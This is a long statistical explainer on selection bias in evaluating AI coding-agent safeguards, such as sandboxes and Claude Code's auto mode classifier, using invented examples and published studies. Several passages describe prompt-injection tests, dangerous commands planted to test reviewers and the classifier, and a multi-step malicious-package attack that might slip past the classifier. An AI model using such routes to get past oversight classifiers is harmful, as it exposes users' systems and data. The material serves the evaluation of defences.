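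Suppose the company in the invented example looks back at the month before it launched the sandbox. In that month, 12 per 1,000 future adopters were harmed, compared with 4.375 per 1,000 other users. The gap of 7.625 per 1,000 is exactly the selection bias, because the example keeps each group's underlying risk constant from month to month. With real users, the earlier gap only estimates the bias, and the estimate is good only if the gap would have stayed the same had nobody adopted the sandbox.

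Harm is rare and often unrecorded, so the comparison should also cover things that plausibly lead to it, such as the number of sessions, the length of action chains and access to live systems. These come in different units. To put them on one scale, divide each difference in averages by the typical spread between users:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_0$ are the averages for future adopters and non-adopters, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations. For a share $p$, such as the share of users with a live database, $s^2$ is $p(1-p)$. The result is called the standardised difference. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 or below −0.1 is worth attention.

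| Month before launch (invented figures; standard deviations in brackets) | Future adopters | Non-adopters | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 25 (20) | 20 (15) | 0.28 |
| Actions per session | 60 (50) | 40 (40) | 0.44 |
| Users who connect the agent to a live database | 30% | 10% | 0.52 |
| Permission prompts rejected, average per user | 3.1% (4) | 3.0% (4) | 0.03 |
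| Users with a harmful event | 1.2% | 0.44% | 0.08 |

The adopters in this table are heavier users with more at stake, and the clearest difference is in live databases. A significance test is the wrong tool here because, with a million users, even the gap of 0.1 percentage points in rejected prompts would be about ten standard errors from zero. That gap is only a fortieth of a standard deviation, so it is almost no help in predicting who adopts.

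The standardised difference in harm, shown in the last row, is 0.08. This is below the usual threshold of 0.1, yet the difference is the whole selection bias and is larger than the sandbox's effect on adopters. Standardised differences in rare events tend to be small because nearly every user in both groups has a value of zero. An analyst should therefore measure the difference in harm as harmed users per 1,000 and compare it with the size of the effect under study, keeping the 0.1 rule for the other rows.

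Some users switched the safeguard on in their first session, so they have no usage data from before adoption. An analyst can compare them with other users only on what was fixed before the choice, such as operating system or subscription plan. Dropping them would leave an estimate for later adopters only, who may have quite different reasons for turning the safeguard on.

### The weeks just before the switch

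An average over the previous month can hide the event that prompted the switch, so the next step is to align adopters' records by switch date and plot them week by week. In Claude Code, the exported mode-change event gives this date. Two to three months of history is a reasonable start. A sharp change shortly before the switch suggests that something happened to these users, and the direction of the error depends on what it was.

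Suppose 1,000 always-takers in the invented example each have a constant risk of 12 in 1,000 per month without the sandbox. Of these, 100 switch it on because they had a harmful event the month before, and the other 900 do so for unrelated reasons. In the month before the switch, about 111 people have a harmful event, those 100 and about 11 of the other 900. In the month after, 6 do. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the sandbox prevented 105 cases, but it prevented only 6, since 12 would be expected without it. The other 99 would have disappeared anyway, because the previous month was unusually bad for the people who reacted to it.

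Labour economists call a similar pattern Ashenfelter's dip. People often enter job training just after their earnings have fallen, and part of the later recovery would have happened without the training. The simplest check is to look further back. In the invented example, the adopters' rate three months before the switch would be 12, and the spike would stand out on the plot.

A new project can create the opposite error. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group of developers has a risk of 4 per 1,000 while working on prototypes. They then move to a live database, where the risk is 12, and switch on the sandbox the same week, which lowers it to 6. Their harm rate has risen from 4 to 6, so the sandbox appears harmful. Unlike a run of bad luck, the added risk from the new project won't fade, and a longer history won't reveal the error if the project and the sandbox always start together.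 The analyst should check whether developers tend to switch on the sandbox when they start a new repository, adopt a new set of tools or move from a personal to a company account. If they often do, the earlier records cover different work, and a before-and-after comparison won't isolate the sandbox's effect.

### Habit or task-by-task choice

Anthropic reports that 25% of sessions start with checks bypassed. This could mean that a quarter of users always bypass them, if everyone runs the same number of sessions, or that every user bypasses them a quarter of the time. In the first case, comparing modes means comparing different people, and the main worries are differences in risk appetite and experience. In the second, it means comparing different tasks done by the same people, so controlling for personality, even perfectly, would not remove the bias.

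The share of each user's sessions that ran with the safeguard on shows which case applies. Users near 0% or 100% have a habit, and those in between switch. This measure needs a minimum number of sessions per user, because someone who uses the sandbox for a random 30% of sessions has a 58% chance of looking perfectly consistent over two sessions, but a chance of less than one in a thousand over twenty. It should exclude sessions in which an administrator fixed the setting and those on either side of a change in the default.

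The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that both kinds of user are common. Respondents rated the autonomy they give their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Tasks may still matter more than the 2.1% suggests, because the remaining 70.3% includes each developer's own way of varying autonomy between activities, along with measurement error. If one developer gives the agent more autonomy in testing and another gives it more in documentation, both are adjusting to the task, yet the two activities can have the same average rating.

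For users who keep the safeguard either on or off, the table of standardised differences is the right check. For those who switch, the analyst can build the same table from one person's sessions, comparing those with the safeguard on and those with it off by project, tools available and time of day. This holds constant whatever is stable about the person, including their general attitude to risk. But if people turn the safeguard on for the sessions that touch the live database, comparing harm within each person will still make the safeguard look worse than it is.

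Mid-session changes need separate treatment. A user may tighten the approval mode because the agent has just done something alarming. If the analyst labels the whole session by its final mode, they will wrongly count the harm that led to the change as having happened under the stricter mode.

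## Checking a published comparison: Claude Code's auto mode

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code and published its evidence for the change. It argues that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts and helps people finish more work. Three of the published figures compare auto mode with an alternative: the rate of serious harm in real sessions, the number of code changes users complete, and the share of dangerous commands caught in a controlled test. The first two are open to selection bias because they come from people who mostly chose their own mode. The controlled test avoids this bias, but its setting is artificial.

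### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant something fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant company-wide, irreversible harm. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested.

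The manual figure is 2.6 times the auto mode figure, but a session was counted only if someone had chosen its approval mode, the account had opted in to data use, and the safety system had flagged it.

Claude Code still started in Manual in May and June, so a session ran in auto mode only if the user or their employer had switched it on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a companion post from Anthropic, describes how engineers at three customer companies decide when to use it. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, switches out of auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies every tool call by hand. Another, at the self-driving company Nuro, switches out of it when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause production-level harm, and auto mode will look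 safer than it is.

This difference in tasks could produce the whole gap. As an invented example, suppose that auto mode has no effect, and that serious harm occurs in 14.1% of flagged sessions on production systems and 1.1% of other flagged sessions. If production work makes up 40% of flagged manual sessions and 10% of flagged auto mode sessions, the overall rates are 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for auto mode sessions. The next section uses an E-value to measure how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain the published ratio.

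Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested. This would be evidence against the explanation if minor harm has little to do with production access. But if every level is a minimum, like "7 or more", the severe cases are also counted at every lower level.

Other choices bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Vorwerck's engineer at Nuro once started an agent at 10 p.m. and left it running until 5 a.m. A session like that has more chances to go wrong because it contains far more actions than one in which a person approves each step, so auto mode would look worse per session than per action. The net direction of the bias is uncertain, though the habit of switching out of auto mode for production work most directly affects the estimate for harm of severity 7 and above.

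Manual approval is also not the right comparison for every adopter. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, users tired of prompts could already set up the sandbox or bypass the checks, and the Gusto engineer had wanted the speed of bypassing them without the risk.

### What consent and flagging do to the figure

The sessions came only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis. Companies with confidential code have a reason not to opt in, so the result may not apply to them. This doesn't by itself bias the comparison between modes, but it would if consent filtered the two groups differently. For example, if careful users in Manual tended to refuse and careful users in auto mode tended to agree, the remaining manual sessions would be unusually risky.

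Flagging is a more serious problem because the published percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the number of flagged sessions may differ between modes for reasons unrelated to harm. In the following made-up example, the system flags every harmful session in both modes, along with many harmless ones.

| Invented figures | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
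| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.063% |

The two modes are equally harmful per session, but the percentages match Anthropic's exactly. Auto mode looks better only because its harmful sessions are mixed with more false alarms.

If the system catches all the harm in both modes, harm per session is the share of sessions flagged multiplied by the harmful share of those flagged. Auto mode then has 62% less harm per session if the system flags both modes equally often, 81% less if it flags auto mode half as often as the other mode, and 52% more if it flags auto mode four times as often. Anthropic has not published the share flagged in either mode, so readers can't tell which case is closest.

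The interpretation also depends on what caused the extra flags. Long sessions contain more commands that might trigger a false alarm, which alone could lower the auto mode percentage. But the system might also flag sessions in which the classifier blocked something dangerous. Those sessions would count as harmless because auto mode had worked, so the lower percentage would partly reflect real protection.

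Anthropic had a good reason to start from flagged sessions. At the rate in the table, a random sample of 1,000 sessions would probably contain no serious harm, and finding 63 cases would mean grading 100,000 sessions. A better design would grade the flagged sessions and a random sample of the unflagged ones, then weight each group by its share of all sessions. Publishing just the number of sessions and flags in each mode would help a good deal and let readers calculate a margin of error. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap with the flag counts in the table, but with only 100 flagged sessions in each mode, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1.7 to 9.5 percentage points, which includes zero.

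### How the grading and the label "manual" matter

The grader counted only harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and the two modes may leave different evidence of what a user asked for. In Manual, a user can permit a deletion with a single keystroke. When auto mode blocks the same deletion, Claude may ask for permission, and the user may grant it in a typed reply. If the grader treats the typed reply as an explicit request but not the keystroke, the deletion counts as unrequested harm in Manual but not in auto mode. Anthropic does not say how the grader handled such cases, or whether it could identify which mode a session had used.

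A model used as the grader may overlook the same kinds of harm as the classifier, which is also a model. It would then miss the damage that the classifier let through. To check for this, people could grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

Users in "Manual approval" also review fewer commands than the name suggests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were very broad, such as one allowing any Python program, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A session in Manual may therefore have run its most dangerous command without anyone reviewing it first.

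Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, and some of its advantage may come from that. This benefits users who have such rules, but someone who has none and reads every prompt would gain less and could be worse off. The figure is at best an estimate for manual approval as people used it that spring.

### Why adopters might finish more work

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). It doesn't say what period this covers, whether it compared these users with their colleagues or with their own earlier output, or whether it adjusted for how much they used the product.

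Part of the increase is probably real. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can keep working while the user is away, and Vorwerck reports that Claude runs nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. The overnight agent at Nuro had produced three pull requests by morning. But the ninefold figure mostly reflects the removal of prompts, which are themselves interruptions, and an uninterrupted agent can spend hours on work that nobody merges.

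The most obvious alternative explanation is that heavy users are more likely to adopt auto mode. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who had started 2,425 sessions since December, or roughly ten a day, and the Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once. People like this face the most prompts, so they have the most to gain from auto mode, and they would produce many pull requests in any mode. As an invented example, suppose heavy users ship 12 pull requests a month and light users ship 6, whatever their mode. If heavy users make up two thirds of adopters and one third of non-adopters, adopters average 10 pull requests and non-adopters average 8, a 25% difference even though auto mode has no effect.

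Companies may also change several things at once. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave auto mode to all 550 employees and introduced a standard workflow for its engineers, in which an agent researches a task, challenges its own assumptions and then writes the code. Its platform engineering manager says the workflow is only possible because of auto mode. If he is right, some of the gain from the workflow is due to auto mode, but a before-and-after comparison of pull requests would count all of it as an effect of auto mode, including any part that came from better instructions.

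The count may also rise even if no more work gets done. Engineers who let an agent run unattended may ask for small, separate changes because these are easier to review the next morning, so one large pull request becomes three. Comparing adopters with similar colleagues in the months before adoption would show how much of the 25% was already there. It would not detect a change in pull request size, which needs a separate measure, such as the amount of code that survives review.

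### The test with planted commands

For the controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

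The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so choice of mode can't bias this comparison. The study observes both decisions on each command, whereas usage data shows a user's month only under the mode the user chose. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two cells of the table follow by subtraction.

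| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both the classifier and a tester had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of them, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers rejected 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked, so an inattentive reviewer is a poor backup for the classifier. A reviewer who saw only a few prompts a day might do much better, but the study did not test that.

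Random error is small, about 2 percentage points either way on each rate. The range of commands is a bigger uncertainty, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor planted. If the list was short, even 1,053 trials would reveal little about other commands. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real cases are often ambiguous, like the branch deletion that the user may have meant for only one machine. In May, Anthropic put the catch rate at roughly 83% for harmful steps that the agent had taken on its own initiative. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test, found that auto mode missed far more on deliberately ambiguous tasks, particularly because file edits could escape the classifier.

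The testers may also have been less careful than real users. They weren't working on their own projects, and a deletion in a disposable environment wouldn't have harmed them, so approving it didn't necessarily mean they weren't paying attention. A developer who recognises the name of the company's main database has more reason to stop. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may read more closely than usual. The 13.6% could therefore be too high or too low for real users, though it would have to be very wrong for the true figure to be 89%.

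Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic attributes the drop to session length, and fatigue is a plausible cause. But selection could also contribute, even in a controlled study. If Anthropic didn't randomise when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

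The study also holds the agent's behaviour fixed, but auto mode may change what users ask it to do. Testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt almost eight times as many for the same number to get through. For a careful user who catches half of the dangerous commands, the break-even is about four and a half times as many. Overnight runs and wider access could plausibly raise the number of attempts, but the study has no data on how much. The harm figures from real sessions include such changes in behaviour, and their ratio was 2.6 rather than eight. Changed behaviour is only one possible reason for this gap, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

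### How strong the case is

Anthropic's figures make a stronger case together than any of them does alone, because they have different weaknesses. Selection bias might explain the gap in real sessions, but it doesn't explain the result with planted commands. That test's artificial setting might have exaggerated the testers' carelessness, a problem that doesn't affect the production data. If auto mode were no better than ordinary manual approval, at least two unrelated errors would have to be making it look better.

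Users' everyday behavior is consistent with this too. They approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they evidently do object when a decision interests them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may reject a plan over taste, and most commands are harmless.

Anthropic's security tests add less to this comparison because Anthropic published no human miss rate for the attacks used. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. These results are good evidence that the classifier improved.

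Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. But with checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. Most of the protection therefore came from the models themselves, leaving auto mode almost nothing to prevent. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times.

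The next day, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it would still miss 11% of the planted commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation on prompt injection. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, using a second package that steals data. Each step would look like ordinary setup, and Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would stop the attack.

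In Gusto's own figures, the classifier denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions from mid-May. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if it wrongly blocked just 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 reviewed actions, all harmless, would still have about a 10% chance of at least one denial. Someone has to examine the denied actions before the count can support a claim about safety.

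Auto mode very probably stops more plainly dangerous commands than the average user does. How much harm it prevents in real use is much less certain, and none of the figures shows that it is safer than a careful engineer working on a production system.

### Cursor's 40%

A claim about Cursor's sandbox needs the same scrutiny, although it concerns interruptions rather than harm. Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (February 2026) reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The Bitcoin Street Journal repeats the figure in *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026).

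Some reduction follows from the design, since Cursor built the sandbox so that commands without network access could run automatically. Its size depends on which users were outside the sandbox. Some of them may have chosen to approve every action, and others may have used Cursor's Run Everything mode, which has no sandbox and never prompts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that agents stop 20 times a session when users must approve every action, 6 times in the sandbox, and never under Run Everything. If users outside the sandbox split equally between the other two modes, their agents stop 10 times on average, and sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than that. If four fifths of them use Run Everything, the average falls to 4, and agents in the same sandbox stop 50% more often than that.

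Cursor also extended the sandbox across macOS, Linux and Windows over about three months. Unless it compared the same operating systems over the same weeks, the 40% could include differences between the systems' users or improvements to the agent.

### Questions to ask of any such figure

- Did a user, an administrator, a default or a random draw decide who had the safeguard? Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, and so does sending the same cases to both reviewers.
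- What did the comparison group run? A useful answer gives the share of each approval mode and the rules that let actions skip review.
- How many sessions were there before and after each filter, in each group? If only the final percentage is public, ask for the counts.
- How many harmful events lie behind the percentage? Ten thousand sessions with three events contain very little information about harm.
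- Who decided what counted as harm, and did they know which sessions had the safeguard?
- Could the safeguard have changed the tasks that people handed over, or how closely they watched?
- Whose choice should the figure inform? A result for the average user may be wrong for someone whose agent can reach a live database.

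## Adjusting for recorded differences and testing for hidden ones

In the invented example, 30% of adopters connect the agent to a live database, compared with 10% of non-adopters. An analyst can remove this difference by comparing only users with the same kind of access, a method called adjustment. How well it works depends on whether the logs contain the reasons people switch the sandbox on. Some of those reasons will be missing, so the analyst also has to judge how much the missing ones matter.

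### Three ways to adjust for a live database

In the invented example, 200 of every 1,000 users are adopters, and 60 of those adopters have a live database. Of the 800 non-adopters, 80 have one. The rates below are consistent with the overall rates of 6 and 4.375.

| Harmed users per 1,000 (invented figures) | Adopters | Non-adopters | Gap | Adopters had they lacked the sandbox (not observable) |
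|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live database | 13 | 21.25 | −8.25 | 26 |
| No live database | 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 6 |

Weighting the two gaps by the share of adopters in each row gives 0.3 × (−8.25) + 0.7 × 0.5 = −2.125. Before adjustment, the sandbox appeared to add about 1.6 harmed users per 1,000, and now it appears to prevent about 2.1. The sign is now right, but the estimate is only about a third of the true effect on adopters, which is −6. The bias has fallen from 7.625 to 3.875. The remaining bias exists because adopters are riskier than non-adopters even within each row, perhaps because their databases are larger or they give the agent wider permissions.

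Matching pairs each adopter with one or more non-adopters who resemble them. With a single yes-or-no characteristic, it gives the same estimate, −2.125. With a dozen characteristics, few users have an exact counterpart, so analysts often match on the propensity score, the estimated probability that a user with given characteristics adopts. Here the score is 60 ÷ 140, or 43%, for users with a live database and 140 ÷ 860, or 16%, for the others.

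Propensity weighting keeps all the non-adopters but counts some more heavily than others. To estimate the effect on adopters, the analyst gives each non-adopter the weight $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the propensity score. The weight is 0.75 for non-adopters with a live database and 0.194 for the rest. The 80 with a live database count as 60 and the other 720 count as 140, which matches the adopters' mix. The non-adopters' weighted harm rate is 8.125 per 1,000, so the gap between adopters and non-adopters is again 6 − 8.125 = −2.125 per 1,000.

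Regression fits an equation that predicts harm from the sandbox setting and the recorded characteristics. The simplest version has one coefficient for the sandbox, which assumes that its effect is the same for everyone. In the example this coefficient is about −1.5, because the regression gives the live-database gap a weight of 23%, whereas the adopters' mix would give it 30%. An analyst who wants the effect on adopters can instead fit the equation to non-adopters alone, use it to predict the adopters' harm without the sandbox, and subtract that prediction from their actual harm.

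All of these methods assume that, among users with the same recorded characteristics, adopters and non-adopters would have suffered equal harm without the sandbox. Statisticians call this unconfoundedness. The methods also require overlap, meaning that every kind of adopter has a counterpart among the non-adopters. If administrators force the sandbox on for everyone with production access, those users have no counterparts. Matching then leaves them unmatched, which at least alerts the analyst, but a regression may estimate their harm without the sandbox by extrapolating from people who work on prototypes.

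### Comparing users with themselves

An analyst can instead compare each person's sandboxed sessions with their other sessions, which controls for anything about the person that doesn't change. In a regression, this means giving every user their own baseline, called a fixed effect. Users who never change the setting don't contribute to the estimate, so it applies only to those who switch.

The method fails if people switch the feature on or off because of the task. In an invented example, every developer in a group runs 5 sessions a month on a live database with the sandbox on and 15 on prototypes with it off. Without the sandbox, serious harm would occur in 8 of every 10,000 database sessions and 1 of every 10,000 prototype sessions. The sandbox halves the database rate to 4 in 10,000. Each developer's sandboxed sessions are therefore still four times as likely to cause serious harm as their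 other sessions, and no information about the developers would change that.

If the logs record the project and the connected tools, it helps to compare sessions that match on those too. But a user who changed the setting between two sessions that look alike still had some reason to, perhaps because the second involved a script that alters every customer record. Narrowing the comparison also leaves fewer sessions, and the analyst relies more heavily on changes whose reasons aren't in the logs.

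Claude Code makes this kind of switching easy, since a user can change mode by pressing Shift+Tab. According to Anthropic, auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to take one must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. If the user switches to Manual for the transfer and it causes harm, a same-user comparison attributes the harm to Manual, even though the user started in auto mode and already wanted to make the transfer.

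### Controlling for what the safeguard changes

The sandbox may influence how risky a session turns out to be and how long it lasts, which is a problem for an analyst who wants to control for both to account for riskier tasks. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, warns that adjusting for variables determined after treatment is "almost always a bad idea". Two invented examples show why. In both, the company assigns the sandbox at random, so there is no selection bias to begin with.

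In the first case, the sandbox works by keeping the agent away from production systems. Without it, 30% of sessions touch production, and with it 10% do. With or without the sandbox, serious harm occurs in 20 of every 10,000 sessions that touch production and 2 of every 10,000 that don't. The sandbox therefore cuts the overall rate from 7.4 to 3.8 per 10,000. But if the analyst controls for whether a session touched production, the estimated effect is zero, because the sandbox prevents harm only by reducing the number of sessions that do.

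In the second, the sandbox has no effect on harm but makes sessions longer by removing prompts. Half the jobs are risky, with harm in 10 of every 10,000 sessions, and half are ordinary, with harm in 2. Every job runs long with the sandbox, but only risky jobs do without it. Among long sessions, the harm rate is therefore 6 per 10,000 with the sandbox and 10 without it, so the sandbox appears to prevent 40% of the harm. The comparison is unfair because all the long sessions without the sandbox are risky jobs, while half of those with it are ordinary. Statisticians call session length a collider because both the sandbox and the riskiness of the job affect it.

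*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025), summarising earlier work, notes that one variable can cause both problems. Controlling for session length therefore isn't enough for an engineer who wants to know how well the sandbox blocks commands, apart from any change in users' behaviour. It would remove the harm caused by longer runs from the estimate, but might also make the remaining sessions incomparable.

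Restricting the data has the same effect as adding a control. The textbook's example is a study of education and wages that includes only people with jobs, although education affects who has a job. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval included only sessions that its safety system had flagged, and the mode may affect which sessions the system flags.

Task risk measured after adoption is seldom harmless to control for, unlike a consequence of the sandbox that has no connection with harm. A developer may switch the sandbox on because a task involves a live database, and may then hand over riskier work because the sandbox is on. An estimate that leaves out task risk is therefore still confounded, but controlling for it removes part of the sandbox's effect. The usual compromise is to control for the user's tasks before adoption, since the sandbox cannot have changed those.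 This works badly for someone who adopts the sandbox on the day a new project begins.

### How studies of coding agents match adopters

Researchers estimating how AI tools affect programmers' output have faced a similar problem. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, which they identified by its configuration files. For every month with many adoptions, they estimated each project's propensity to adopt from its age and activity, including releases, issues and active users. They included activity from each of the previous six months separately, so that a growing project would not match a declining one with the same current activity. They then matched each adopter with the three non-adopters in the same programming language that had the closest propensities, which gave 1,380 different comparison projects.

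He and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters, so a constant difference between the groups cancels out. In the invented sandbox example, the adopters' rate falls from 12 to 6 when the sandbox launches and the non-adopters' rate stays at 4.375, which gives the correct effect of −6 without any matching. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without adoption. To test this, He and colleagues looked for "effects" in the months before adoption, when there should be none, and all five outcomes passed.

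After projects adopted Cursor, warnings from an automatic code checker rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 42%. The researchers, He and colleagues, acknowledge that expertise, team practices or project complexity could still have influenced both adoption and the results. A test on the months before adoption would not detect a confounder that appears at the same time as Cursor, such as a new lead developer. The propensity models distinguished adopters from non-adopters with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers count this as strong performance, but it also means that the groups differed considerably and close matches were scarcer.

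Adoption may affect one of their controls. The models adjust for lines of code in each month, including months after adoption, and Cursor increased the amount of code that projects added. The 42% therefore probably leaves out some of the complexity that came from having more code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched individual developers, using data on more than 100,000 people. People tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so an adopter would look more productive than a typical non-adopter even if the tool did nothing. The paper therefore compared each adopter with a developer who had also submitted code for review on the corresponding date (for some tools, in the corresponding week), choosing the one with the closest number of commits over the previous 11 weeks.

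The comparison developers came from exactly one year earlier because, by 2025, a developer with no visible AI tool might have been using one privately, and people who still hadn't adopted one might have been unusually inactive. This approach would not suit a study of harm from agents. The model behind an agent can change several times in a year, so the comparison would mix the sandbox's effect with a year of improvements to the agent.

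A placebo test from the same study would be easier to apply to safety features. Demirer and colleagues applied their method to GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and found that commits rose by 137% in the first week. By weeks 21 to 30 the estimate had fallen to 14%, with a standard error of 11 points, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate for Docker, a tool for packaging software that may really help developers, settled at 23%. For coding agents that work alongside the developer it was 109%, much too large for busy spells alone to explain. A company studying its sandbox could run the same test on a setting that cannot affect safety, such as the editor's colour theme. If harm also changes after people switch themes, some of the sandbox's apparent effect probably comes from what users are doing when they explore the settings.

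### When experiments checked the adjustment

Randomised trials can show whether adjustment gave the right answer. For autocomplete, an earlier kind of AI tool that suggests code as the developer types, Demirer and colleagues' adjusted estimate was 36% more commits. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 4,867 developers, gave a random subset access to such a tool, and found 26% more completed tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so this result is compatible with the adjusted estimate of 36%, but it would also have been compatible with an estimate of 10%. These trials also tested only autocomplete. For agents, Demirer and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced developers became 19% less productive, though with tools from early 2025.

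Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, ran a much larger test using 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook. In each, some users were eligible to see an advertisement and a control group was not. The researchers first calculated the true effect from the random assignment. They then set the control group aside and compared eligible users who had seen the advertisement with eligible users who hadn't, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do.

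They could adjust for over 5,000 user features, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's predictions of who would respond. One method matched users within bands of the propensity score. The other, double machine learning, used flexible models to predict both exposure and outcome from the features, then related the unpredicted part of exposure to the unpredicted part of the outcome. The table gives the median lift, the percentage increase in an outcome caused by the advertisement.

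| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method gave median estimates three to five times too high. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook runs a separate auction each time it decides whether to show someone an advertisement, and it didn't keep the details of those auctions for later analysis, so even a more sophisticated model couldn't adjust for them.

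The size of this error doesn't apply to safeguards. Facebook's system deliberately looks for people who are likely to respond, whereas nobody targets the sandbox at users who are about to lose a database. Selection into the sandbox may be weaker, and it may bias the estimate in either direction. But an agent company would probably have far fewer than 5,000 useful features to adjust for, and it can't see the main reasons for adoption, such as what the user plans to do next week, just as the researchers couldn't see the auctions.

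A trial of a workplace wellness programme is a closer parallel, because people chose whether to take part. According to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, almost 5,000 University of Illinois employees volunteered for the study. The researchers offered health screening and activities to about 3,300 of them, chosen at random, and over half accepted. Among those offered the programme, 7.2% of participants left their jobs during the first year, compared with 15.4% of non-participants. But 10.8% of everyone offered the programme left, against 12% of the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. A firm that could compare only participants with non-participants might mistakenly conclude that the programme halved staff turnover.

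In the published study, *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, the raw difference in job exits between participants and non-participants was 8.0 percentage points. Adding controls, which an algorithm chose from a large set covering health, work and past behaviour, reduced the difference to 6.3 points. In the experiment, the estimated effect of participating was a reduction of 2.3 points, and the adjusted estimate lies outside its 95% confidence interval, which runs from a reduction of about 5.6 points to an increase of about 1. The Incidental Economist reports that the controls left the differences unchanged, which is slightly too harsh, since they removed about a fifth of the difference in job exits.

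People who already intended to leave may have seen little point in joining, and records of their past health would not show that intention. Similarly, a developer trying out an agent for a week may ignore its safety settings and cause little harm because they stop using it. The study also found that participants were less likely than others to have very high or very low medical spending. A regression in which participation can only rise or fall steadily with spending would miss this pattern. The same problem would arise with session counts if sandbox adopters are mostly moderate users, with beginners unaware of the setting and the heaviest users too impatient for it.

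These cases show that a long list of controls is weak evidence that adjustment has worked, and that a result may be wrong even if it barely changes when the analyst adds controls. They don't show that adjustment always fails.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Since the logs can't show that nothing is missing, an analyst can ask how much would have to be missing to overturn the result. The E-value answers this for a risk ratio, the harm rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the formula for a ratio above 1:

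$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

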